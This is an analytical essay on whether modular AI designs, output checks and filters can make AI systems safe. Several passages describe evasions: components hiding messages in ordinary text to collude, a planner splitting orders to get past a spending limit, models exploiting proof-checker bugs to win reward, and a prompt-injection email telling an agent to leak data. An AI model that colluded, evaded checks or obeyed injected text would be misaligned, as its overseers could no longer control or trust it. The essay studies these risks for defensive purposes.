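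In the opposite design, the planner is a single frontier model from the start. It can handle the refurbished chairs and might be able to organise the whole office move. It could also do the critic's job, so it is at least as capable as the rest of the system combined. Splitting its work among ten roles doesn't change this if the same model fills all ten. The company gets more documents and may catch some mistakes by comparing them, but nobody can explain the process that produces each document, so if a "supplier assessor" gives Northgate the highest score, the manager still doesn't know why.

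The scaffold limits what this planner can do, however clever it is. The planner can't place a single £50,000 order, because the £10,000 spending check would stop it. Soares's premise 3 covers a component's ability but not its opportunities, which engineers can restrict separately. They may not restrict them well enough, since a clever planner might split the £50,000 into six smaller orders.

### Components with aims of their own

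Carlsmith has more hope for this approach than Soares does. He describes open agency as an attempt to build "more transparent agents out of still-opaque ML [machine learning] components" and would consider success a big win. He has two concerns, which he calls feasibility and competitiveness.

People may not be able to build a system that is both capable enough and usefully transparent. Its written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answers, as already happens with current models. The most advanced systems may also need concepts that humans don't have, and become less capable if developers restrict them to human concepts.

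Carlsmith stresses that the components could have aims of their own. A component that can make plans and pursue goals might seek power, alone or with others. Components could coordinate by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text or in a shared memory. They might even coordinate without communicating, if each could work out how the others were likely to reason.

By 2008 Dennett had second thoughts about his own theory. He regretted the word "committee" because it suggested a cooperative bureaucracy with clear reporting lines. He now thought brain cells compete with one another for energy, raw materials and influence. He contrasted them with computers, in which every circuit gets the power it needs and no process has to struggle to survive.

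That contrast favors modular AI. A critic model's survival doesn't depend on overruling the planner, so being a component doesn't in itself lead it to develop aims. But training could still produce them. If developers reward a planner whenever the critic accepts its proposals, the planner may become good at getting proposals accepted without necessarily becoming good at choosing suppliers.

Carlsmith has also conceded a point that weakens premise 3. In an earlier essay, he pointed out that a component may have far fewer abilities and options than the system it belongs to, and that this plausibly makes the component easier to keep safe.

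His account of why AI motivations are hard to control helps explain this. Nobody can safely test whether an AI would refuse a real chance to seize power, because the test would give it that chance. As AI systems become more capable, more situations offer them dangerous options, so fewer are safe to use as tests. The model that finds delivery dates never gets such an option, so its testers can try it on the same kinds of email it will process at work. It is harder to vouch for a frontier model that plans a large company's spending. The concession therefore helps only where engineers actually limit a component's abilities or options.

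Carlsmith worries that an open agency may be uncompetitive even if people can build one. Developers might reach the same level of ability faster or more cheaply if they let the system reason in a form nobody can read, trained it end to end, or gave its components a shared memory of unreadable data. He guesses that open agency will eventually carry a significant "tax", especially if developers try to put more of the important thinking into the readable parts.

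Soares's worry about speed is similar, but Carlsmith thinks the disadvantage may sometimes be worth accepting. Customers may want systems they can read and steer, which would give companies some commercial reason to build them. Even a very expensive system could be useful if people trusted it, since they could use it occasionally to help make other systems safe.

### Whether diverse components would conspire

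In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that engineers can readily prevent AI systems from colluding against their users, even if the systems are superintelligent and nobody trusts them individually. He reprinted the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). The argument concerns systems that answer questions, including questions about what to do, and Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

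| Condition | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | A few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector can ruin it |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Messages pass through a few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with actions the others can observe | Made once, with little to observe |
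| Knowledge | Every system knows the circumstances above | The systems lack this knowledge |

Drexler thinks engineers have practical reasons to create the conditions in the right-hand column. Several different models will produce a better range of proposals than one, and a varied group of critics is more likely to find their faults. Fixed models that treat each problem separately also give more stable results. Because he claims only that designs resistant to collusion exist, he thinks an opponent would need to show that capable systems would collude in practically any design.

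Suppose the purchasing agent's planner favours Northgate for reasons other than the company's. The company could send the ranking to three critics from different developers, reward each one for finding a cheaper acceptable offer, and prevent them from exchanging messages. If even one critic pointed out that Halden would save £280, the manager could ask why the planner had not chosen it.

It is less clear that this would work against extremely capable systems. If they could all do better by cooperating against their users than by exposing one another, they would have a reason to look for a way to do it. Blocking their messages might not stop them if Carlsmith is right that they could coordinate by reasoning about one another. Drexler replies that systems clever enough to infer that others exist would also infer that some of them, including judges and competitors, were unlike themselves, and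 would see that a conspiracy was risky.

This reply is fairly convincing when the components really are different, but much less so when one model fills several roles, which Drexler also allows. Three critics that are copies of the planner's model share its training and probably its blind spots. If training left a preference for Northgate in the weights, every copy might approve the choice without any coordination. Models from different developers may share some preferences too, because they learn from much of the same text.

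The critic components in Drexler's design wouldn't make the planner more readable either. They might block an overpayment to Northgate, but the company still wouldn't know why the planner had proposed it. Drexler can accept this because he aims to get safe results from components that nobody has to trust.

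## The case that checks at the boundaries can replace reading the components

A third group of authors would leave the components opaque and check their output against a *specification*, a precise statement of what the output must satisfy. A reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay on language models gave an example where this seems plainly right. If a model suggests mathematical proofs and a separate program verifies them, there is little point in asking how interpretable the model is.

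### A model that writes proofs and a program that checks them

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements together with their proofs. Its core program, the *kernel*, accepts a proof only if every step follows from Lean's axioms and rules or from theorems that the kernel has already checked. The kernel checks a step that a language model guessed in the same way as a step that a professor wrote.

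An AI model may use billions of weights and a great deal of trial and error to find a proof, but nobody has to follow that search. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers used AI agents and a proof checker called Rocq to verify xv6, the core of a small operating system. The verified program has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million. The researchers didn't need to inspect the proof, because Rocq checked it. They also found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed it.

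In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, but only some of the output went through a checker. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, a version of the theorem and proof that Lean can check.

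OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts used. The company revised fourteen more. In a formal proof, the kernel would normally reject a step that depends on a wrong sign, but in an ordinary manuscript somebody has to notice the error.

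Without a formalisation, a manuscript is fluent text from an opaque component, and a specialist has to judge it line by line, which is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and thought seven were relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He is mainly worried about the majority that Lean hasn't checked. OpenAI had been more careful with an earlier and much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Its staff helped to formalise those proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

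A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the English argument it was based on is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a bad proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT worked out the correct factors and produced a proof that Lean accepted.

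Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the English paper requires control over four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and reaches its result by a different calculation. They don't claim the English proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

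So a system can produce a result that deserves confidence alongside a readable but unreliable explanation, and checking the result doesn't make the explanation more reliable. If the purchasing company verified that every payment was within budget, it would still have no better reason to believe the planner's claim of a "good delivery record".

### The statement and the checker

Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) points out that a correct proof of a flawed statement is mathematically meaningless. A model that can choose its own statement could prove an easier one that looks much the same.

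*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems try to prove conjectures, checks proofs without requiring people to trust the model. The benchmark supplies the Lean statement, and the model supplies only the proof. A program called Comparator then checks that the statement and every definition it depends on are identical to those in the trusted copy. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. The model works in a separate container with no network access. People still have to trust the statement, the kernel, Comparator and its isolated environment.

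These precautions respond to real failures. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command report success when the kernel had not verified a proof. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports that one Lean update fixed three soundness bugs in the kernel itself, which let it accept false statements. AI testing had found all three, and an OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two different proofs of "False", a statement from which every other statement follows.

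In another case, the fault was in the code around the kernel. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) had models propose proofs for controllers and audited the results by reading a log. A submission could forge the log, and the audit accepted a proof of "False". The researchers replaced the audit with a program that examines the proof's dependencies directly.

Developers have fixed all these faults, and AI systems helped to find several of them. But when developers reward a model for getting proofs accepted, it earns the same reward for exploiting a hole in the checker as for writing a real proof. The checker therefore has to withstand more capable attacks as models improve. A checker can be small enough for people to study closely, which helps. People can also prove the checker itself correct. *Keel* (2026) does this for a checker that runs inside the Linux operating system. Programs can supply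 a proof that they are safe to run there, and Keel checks it. Claude Code and Gemini helped to write the proofs about Keel, but the paper relies on Lean for their correctness.

### A filter in front of the payment tool

Most modules don't produce proofs, but engineers can apply a similar idea to them through *assume-guarantee reasoning*. They show what one module delivers on the assumption that its input meets some condition, and then show that the module before it always meets that condition. If *A* is the condition and *P* is the property people want, the argument is:

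1. Module 1 delivers *P* whenever its input satisfies *A*.
2. Module 2 always delivers output that satisfies *A*.
3. So the combination, with module 2 feeding module 1, delivers *P*.

Suppose the purchasing company lets its agent buy supplies without human approval but wants to limit what the agent spends. Condition *A* is that each payment request names a supplier on the accountants' list, asks for no more than £500, and is one of the first twenty that day. Property *P* is that the agent spends at most £10,000 a day, all of it with listed suppliers. Module 1 is the payment tool, and an engineer can establish premise 1 by reading the tool's code and confirming that it pays each request once, to the right supplier and for the right amount.

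Nobody can establish premise 2 by reading the weights of module 2, the planner. The "always" in premise 2 covers every instruction, web page and old note that the planner might receive. Logicians call a claim of this form Π₁, as *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* explains. It states that no input and no number of steps leads to a violation. Ten thousand successful tests don't prove such a claim, because a single counterexample would still refute it.

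A proof of safety covers every case, provided its axioms are consistent. If the safety claim were false, some input would lead to a violation after a finite number of steps. We could then prove the violation from the same axioms by working through those steps, which would contradict the first proof and make the axioms inconsistent. But nobody has such a proof for a large language model that plans purchases.

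The company can get round this by putting a filter between the planner and the payment tool. The filter is a few lines of ordinary code that forward a request if it satisfies *A* and refuse it otherwise. Module 2 is now the planner and filter together, and its output satisfies *A* whatever the planner writes. If the filter forwards *n* payments in a day, of amounts *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>n</sub>, then:

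*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *a*<sub>n</sub> ≤ *n* × £500 ≤ 20 × £500 = £10,000

This calculation doesn't depend on the planner's goals, so the limit holds whether the planner is honest, confused or under a fraudster's control. It also holds if the planner splits a £50,000 order into six smaller ones that would each pass the company's original check. With the filter, spending £50,000 takes at least five days, and somebody may notice before then.

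Some details are easy to get wrong. The payment count must persist through a restart, and two simultaneous requests must not both go through as the twentieth. The planner must not be able to edit the supplier list or pay in some other way, such as by typing a company card number into a website. If the count resets at midnight, the agent can spend £10,000 just before midnight and another £10,000 just after without breaking the rule.

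The filter would also refuse a legitimate purchase, such as a single payment of £9,240 to Northgate for the 40 chairs. But the planner could order the chairs two at a time, and all twenty payments of £462 would pass. Twenty payments of £448 to Halden would also pass if Halden were on the list. The company can be certain that it will spend no more than £10,000 and still not know which supplier the planner favours, or why.

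### Rules about where data may go

A spending limit reduces the damage that a hijacked planner can do, but it doesn't prevent the hijacking. One way to hijack an agent is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise some emails for a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send a private message to the attacker. Training a model to resist such tricks helps, but doesn't guarantee that it will resist them.

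A system called FIDES attaches labels to data that record whether it comes from a trusted source and who may see it. When an agent combines several pieces of data, the result gets the most restrictive of their labels, so a summary that draws on one untrusted email is untrusted. Ordinary code checks each important action against a policy before allowing it. The policy might forbid sending a message once untrusted text has reached the planner.

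A strict policy of this kind would stop many agents as soon as they opened their inboxes. FIDES reduces the problem by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text. If it needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting, a second model with no access to tools can read the email and answer yes or no. An attacker may be able to make this answer false, but can't easily fit new instructions into it.

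Costa and colleagues at Microsoft tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks on. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed without attacks.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
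| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

In banking, then, the guarantee nearly halved the number of tasks completed. FIDES lost less than an ordinary agent under the same kind of policy, except in travel, where GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, which reasons better, its travel score rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are old now, and current ones might do better. But many of the banking failures came from the policy itself, because those tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which a defence against injected instructions is supposed to prevent.

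CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, also guarantees that data flows only where it is allowed to, and it too completes fewer tasks as a result. The model that plans the work never sees the untrusted data.

A guarantee about data flow doesn't ensure that the agent makes good decisions. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the untrusted descriptions of the transactions, and GPT-4o didn't retrieve them. It classified a transaction as suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password. The policy allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

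Costa and colleagues also assume that the model itself is trustworthy, although it may make mistakes. Their policies are meant to stop outsiders from steering it. If training had left a planner with a preference for Northgate, the planner could act on that preference even when all its input came from trusted sources, and a rule about untrusted data would not apply.

### Guarantees about the physical world

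David Dalrymple, known as davidad, proposes the most ambitious version of this position, the Open Agency Architecture. It starts with a formal model of the relevant part of the world and a formal specification of what people want. A powerful AI system then does the engineering, and its designs must pass a check against the specification. Dalrymple's answer to Soares's dilemma depends on this check.

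Davidad doesn't mind if people say his plan avoids the central problem of alignment, if that problem is building a system humanity could happily defer to forever. He called the plan a compromise, motivated by short timelines and too little theoretical progress.

Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
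- The *specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* supplies a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The payment filter is a simple case. Its world model is little more than the fact that a payment of £500 reduces the company's balance by £500, and its specification is the daily limit. An electricity grid needs a much richer world model that includes weather, demand and equipment failures. Ammann suggests in *Safeguarded AI* that a specification could set an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to its probability if the system did nothing.

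The controller of such a grid might be a neural network that nobody can explain. The verifier wouldn't need to explain it, because some certificates are hard to find but much easier to check. Ammann's main example is the Lyapunov function, which works rather like energy. For a system that should settle at a resting point, this is a function *V* that equals zero at that point, is positive everywhere else, and gets smaller with every step of the controller:

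*V*(next state) < *V*(current state)

Finding a function *V* that meets certain mathematical conditions proves that the controlled system will settle down. A neural network can learn *V*, and that network can be as opaque as the controller. People only have to trust the checker that confirms *V* meets the conditions and the model that predicts the system's next state.

In physical systems, refusing to act can be dangerous. The payment filter can always refuse, and at worst the office gets no chairs, but a grid controller that refuses to act might cause the blackout it was meant to prevent. Ammann describes designs in which a monitor watches the main controller, a backup controller can take over, and the proof covers all three together.

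Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds this work through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which has changed since 2024. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could be economically useful under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful systems should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that he cancelled the next stage of the programme's machine-learning work because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon, without a dedicated team. The programme moved £18 million from that work into tools for modelling and proof.

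The programme also dropped a planned second round of physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it now provides £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, Ammann has become its director, and davidad is a technical advisor. In a May 2026 plan, Ammann describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA said it made the change because AI was progressing quickly and cyber defence was urgent. But software is also the area where the approach is most likely to succeed, because a processor has an exact rule for every instruction and engineers can state precisely what a firewall must block. The programme's results there will be weak evidence about whether the approach would work for a hospital or an economy.

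### Tasks without a specification

The main objection is that most open-ended tasks have no adequate world model or specification. Suppose the office manager asks the agent to organise the move to Leeds without upsetting the staff. Nobody has formally defined "upset", and no equation predicts how forty people will react to a new seating plan.

Developers could train one network to predict the reactions and another to score them. A verifier might then prove that the agent's plan gets a high score. But the proof would cover only what two opaque networks compute, and the company would have to trust those networks as much as it once had to trust the planner. LeCun's cost module has the same problem if it contains a trained network. A more capable planner may make the problem worse, because a search through many plans is likely to find some that score well only because the networks are wrong about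 them.

Davidad admits that people would struggle to write a formal model of the relevant science without help from AI. In an online discussion of his plan, another participant said the hard problem was building a system safely while it gains knowledge its makers lack, and guessed that the problem would arise even while the model was being built. Davidad replied that work on the model would mostly consolidate what scientists already know, and that the superhuman ingenuity would go into the engineering.

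Ammann acknowledges that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A large part of her programme aims to help people write specifications and find what is missing from them. She lists as an open question how much AI can contribute to this work if people aren't sure it is aligned and reliable.

Concentrating what people have to understand into one statement is still an improvement in many cases. The xv6 researchers had to understand one theorem to know what their 1.6 million lines had proved, and no human could have reviewed all those lines. To check anything about the staff's feelings about the move, however, the company would first have to write the theorem.

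Checks are most useful when a good answer is much easier to recognise than to find. Mathematical proof is the ideal case, and choosing a supplier isn't much like it. The company could specify that the planner must always pick the cheapest offer that meets the written conditions. The filter could enforce this, and Halden would get the order. But a few lines of code could then choose the supplier without a planner. The company uses a planner because it wants judgement about things like reliability, and it has no specification for good judgement.

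The filter could still limit the effects of bad judgement, for instance with a rule that no supplier may receive more than 40% of the quarter's spending. That rule would apply equally to a planner with a hidden preference for Northgate and to one that had honestly concluded that Northgate was best. The company couldn't learn from the filter's record of accepted and refused payments what either planner would do with a larger budget or without a filter.

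## Whether the work is really divided the way the design says

A payment filter works no matter how the planner and the critic divide the rest of the job, but readable plans and separate critics help only if each module does what its name suggests. If the purchasing agent's critic approves whatever the planner ranks first without checking it, the log will still show a proposal and an approval for every order, and the manager will think two components examined each one.

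The surest way to check whether a module does its assigned job is to compare its output with what a person doing that job properly would produce. Researchers did this in 2020 for some small networks that answered questions about pictures and short texts.

### A module called "find the dogs"

A *neural module network* turns a sentence into a short program and runs the program with trained modules. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", one module finds the dogs in a picture, another keeps only the black ones, and a third counts. The program is:

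equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The program outputs "true" if the number of dogs equals the number of black dogs. Anyone can read it and look at what each module passes on, which made compositional neural networks seem interpretable. But earlier researchers had mostly checked the modules by looking at a few examples. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured what the modules did.

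The experiments used two collections of questions. In NLVR2, a network receives two pictures and a sentence and has to determine whether the sentence is true of the pictures. In DROP, it receives a passage and has to answer a question about it, often by comparing or adding numbers. For instance, the question might ask for the longest touchdown in a report of a football game.

For NLVR2, an object detector draws boxes around the things in each picture. Every module gives each box a probability, so find[dogs] should give high probabilities to boxes with dogs and low ones to the rest. Experts drew the correct boxes for each module in 536 examples. A module's box counted as a match if its probability was above 0.5 and it overlapped enough with one of the experts' boxes. The researchers combined *precision* (the share of the module's boxes that matched) and *recall* (the share of the experts'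 boxes that the module found) into a score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1. Even perfect modules could have scored only 0.89, because the detector didn't always offer a suitable box. The researchers also supplied the correct program for every sentence, so a badly written program couldn't cause a low score.

| Network | Correct answers | Match with the experts' boxes (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided network | 71.7% | – |
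| Modules, with a flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules, with a counter that only adds | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Modules, with a light counter that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with each module's words isolated from the rest of the sentence | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same as the light counter, with extra training for find and filter | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Light counter, isolated words and extra training | 68.7% | 0.47 |

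With the flexible counter, the modular network answered almost as many questions correctly as the undivided one, but its modules' outputs barely resembled the experts' boxes. In one example, the find module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but the counter still returned the right number, three.

The best combination of changes raised the match to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, but 0.47 is little more than half of what was possible. It is also an average, and scores varied widely between objects. The find module's label was fairly accurate for familiar objects but almost meaningless for rare ones. The module scored 0.71 on dogs, which are common in NLVR2, and 0.05 on safety pins.

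Making modules do what their labels say doesn't always reduce accuracy. A test on DROP compared the modules' outputs with passages that people had marked for 215 questions. Adding training targets for some modules reduced the mismatch, as measured by an error score, from 11.2 to 6.5, and the score for correct answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

Another DROP experiment included a module called "extract-answer", which skipped all the intermediate steps and went straight to an answer, much like the purchasing company's fifty-first step, "deal with anything unusual". Without it, the other modules matched their labels better, but the score for correct answers fell from 63.5 to 60.8.

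The evidence is mixed on whether modules that do their stated jobs also cope better with new kinds of question. If they did, developers would want them for that reason alone. One DROP network was trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested on questions about minimums and "less than". Extra targets for its modules raised its score on the new questions from 32.3 to 78.3. But on the pictures, the researchers found no such benefit, and the network whose modules matched their labels worst tended to do best on new kinds of sentence.

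### How training lets modules trade jobs

The models were small, so we can't infer much about current systems from the numbers, but the cause of the problem is unrelated to model size.

End-to-end training reduces only one error, the difference between the final answer and the right one. Let *f* be the first module and *g* the second, so that the system's answer to an input *x* is *g*(*f*(*x*)). Let *T* be any way of scrambling *f*'s output that a later step, *T*<sup>−1</sup>, can undo. Now suppose the first module scrambles its output before passing it on, and the second unscrambles it before doing anything else:

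*g*(*T*<sup>−1</sup>(*T*(*f*(*x*)))) = *g*(*f*(*x*))

The messages between the modules are now completely different, but every final answer is the same, and so is the error, so nothing in the training favours the version whose messages people can read. One module can also do part of another's job. For a sentence like "There are two black dogs", the find module can pick out only the black dogs and the filter module can pass everything on, and the count will be correct.

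A varied set of questions makes this harder. If find picks out only black dogs, the two counts for "All the dogs are black" will always be equal, and the network will output "true" even when there is a brown dog in the picture. Training should correct that error, but it can do so by changing a different module. The flexible counter receives information about the picture as well as the probabilities from find and filter, so it can learn to identify some of the objects itself. In an example from the paper, the network correctly classified "All the dogs are black" as false even though its find module had missed one of the dogs.

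This explains why the simpler counters helped. A counter that can only add up probabilities can't repair the find module's mistakes, so training has to correct the find module itself. But pure addition can miscount, because twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object that isn't there. The light counter ignores such boxes and has fewer than 300 adjustable numbers, which leaves it little room to take over another module's work.

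A module can also take on another module's job because of how its input words are represented. In modern language networks, the representation of each word depends on the words around it. In "red car", the representation of "car" may already include redness, so find[car] may select only red cars and leave nothing for filter[red] to remove. One network selected none when asked to find llamas, presumably because the word "eating" elsewhere in the sentence made it look for llamas that were eating. The researchers reduced this problem by blanking out the other words.

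Making the interface narrower doesn't necessarily prevent the same fault. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a list of concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wings and the shape of its beak, and then predicts the species from those predictions alone. The first part often passes on probabilities instead of yes or no, and these can carry other information. If developers train both parts together, a value of 0.93 for "red wings" may come to indicate water in the background, while 0.91 doesn't. A person would read both values as "yes", but the second part can use the difference. Researchers call this *concept leakage*. Passing on only "yes" or "no" allows less leakage, but may make the predictions worse.

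Giving each module its own training target is the more direct remedy. Subramanian and colleagues trained find and filter on questions such as "Are there any red cars?", using a collection in which people had already marked the objects. This method requires someone to know the right intermediate answer. The purchasing company could easily write targets for a module that discards late deliveries, but it would have more trouble with one that assesses a supplier's reliability, because it has no specification for that judgement.

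Researchers can also let modules form during training and label them afterwards. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained small networks to move around grids, with a penalty for connections between distant neurons. They used an algorithm to locate the clusters of neurons that formed, then altered the weights to find out what each cluster did. Separate clusters controlled movement in different directions. The networks became somewhat less successful as the penalty increased. In a task where the agent had to reach one of two keys, both clusters still used information about which key was the target, however strong the penalty was. These labels are based on experiments rather than a designer's intention, but the networks had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons each.

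### When a split preserves behaviour

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a definition of a successful split. They start with a trained classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, and make one smaller network for each category. The split succeeds only if these parts together behave like the original and differ substantially from one another.

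They measure behaviour on close calls, meaning inputs that a small change would move into another category. Two classifiers can get the same overall test score and still differ on these. If *S<sub>i</sub>* is the set of units (such as neurons) that part *i* uses, and *S* is the set that the whole network uses, the conditions are:

Pr(the parts' answer ≠ the original's answer, given a close call) ≤ ε

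|*S<sub>i</sub>* ∩ *S<sub>j</sub>*| / |*S<sub>i</sub>* ∪ *S<sub>j</sub>*| ≤ γ, for every two parts *i* and *j*

|*S<sub>i</sub>*| / |*S*| ≤ 1 − η, for every part *i*

The researchers allowed the parts to disagree with the original on at most 10% of close calls (ε = 0.1) and any two parts to share at most half of the units they used between them (γ = 0.5). They required each part to leave out at least 30% of the network (η = 0.3).

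The conditions on overlap and size prevent a method from presenting the same network as several different parts. An existing method called Wanda in effect did this. Its parts disagreed with the original on only about 1% of close calls, but the most similar parts shared 99.4% of their units. A company does something similar when it uses one model to fill ten roles.

The researchers' own method met all the conditions for a small language network that sorted short texts into 14 categories. The parts disagreed with the original on 5.2% of close calls, or 6.4% with an allowance for sampling error. No two parts shared more than 36% of their units, and each was half the size of the original. But the method failed on a news-sorting task with four categories, where disagreement reached 21%, and on both of the image classifiers they tested. They conclude that language networks largely keep their behaviour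 when split and vision networks don't. The evidence for the claim about language networks is thin, because the method succeeded on only one of two language tasks.

Even in the successful case, the worst of the 14 parts was wrong on about half of its close calls, and the other parts corrected for this. The definition applies to the combined answer, so it doesn't guarantee that any single part is reliable. The researchers leave larger models to future work. Splitting a classifier by category is also quite different from dividing an agent into a planner and a critic.

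Testing close calls does carry over. Suppose the purchasing company replaced its planner with one module that assesses prices and another that assesses reliability. The old and new systems would probably agree whenever one supplier was cheaper and more reliable. The company would learn more by comparing them on orders like the one for the 40 chairs, where Halden was £280 cheaper and Northgate had the better-known record.

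### Critics that stay in role

Developers of language-model systems usually take a finished model and use a prompt to assign it a role, such as planner or critic. Because the planner and critic haven't been trained together, training hasn't shifted work between them, though it could if developers trained whole systems on their final results. Even so, a model prompted to act as a critic may not criticise.

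For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 traces (full records of a system's run) from seven systems in which several language-model agents worked together on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts closely read 150 of the traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure. To make the definitions clear enough for others to apply, three people independently labelled 15 traces, five at a time, and revised the list after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

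OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the whole collection. In a test, its labels agreed well with the experts' (0.77 on the same scale), although it missed about a quarter of the failures they had marked.

Agents disobeying their role presumably account for only 1.5% of all failures, not of traces, since the shares of the 14 kinds of failure add up to about 100%. In one case from ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, the product officer agent ended a discussion without the chief executive agent's agreement. When the researchers changed the workflow to give the chief executive the last word, ChatDev's success rate rose by 9.4%.

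Agents sometimes stay in their roles without doing the jobs that a reader of the diagram would expect. Missing or incomplete checking makes up another 8.2% of the failures, and incorrect checking 9.1%. Many of the checking agents did only superficial work even though their prompts told them to be thorough. A chess program from ChatDev passed its reviews because the code compiled, but nobody had tested it against the rules of chess, and it was unusable.

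Checkers still had some value. Systems with explicit checkers generally had fewer failures, and ChatDev's success rate rose by 15.6% when the researchers added a step that checked the program against the task's overall aim.

The systems in the study failed at between 41% and 87% of their tasks, but they used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these rates are out of date. A more lasting limitation is that the labels come from reading traces. Subramanian and colleagues could compare each module's output with the experts' boxes, but a reader of a trace has no independent record of what a good critic would have flagged. If the critic writes a fluent approval that has little to do with the offers it was given, the reader could easily mistake it for a careful one.

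*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same categories to agents that estimate probabilities, and finds similar problems even in systems whose diagrams showed the right components. In one system, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, the agents criticised one another's views and dropped a correct minority view under pressure to agree.

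*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies what goes wrong between agents, but covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it leaves out the case where the counter returned "three" while find produced nonsense. The division of labour can fail without visibly affecting the result, at least until an unusual case arrives. The paper also warns that superficial monitoring could make an unreliable system look trustworthy.

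The purchasing company could use the method from the dog pictures. It could give the critic 100 sound rankings and 100 with planted faults, such as chairs at £260 or a delivery date of 20 March. If the critic approved 90 of the faulty ones, its recall would be 10%, and the manager would know its approvals meant very little. A good score would support the label only for the kinds of fault the company had planted.

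### Many services or one general model

Even if every module does its stated job, some may contribute far more of the system's ability than others. Soares's dilemma is much more pressing if one module supplies nearly all of it.

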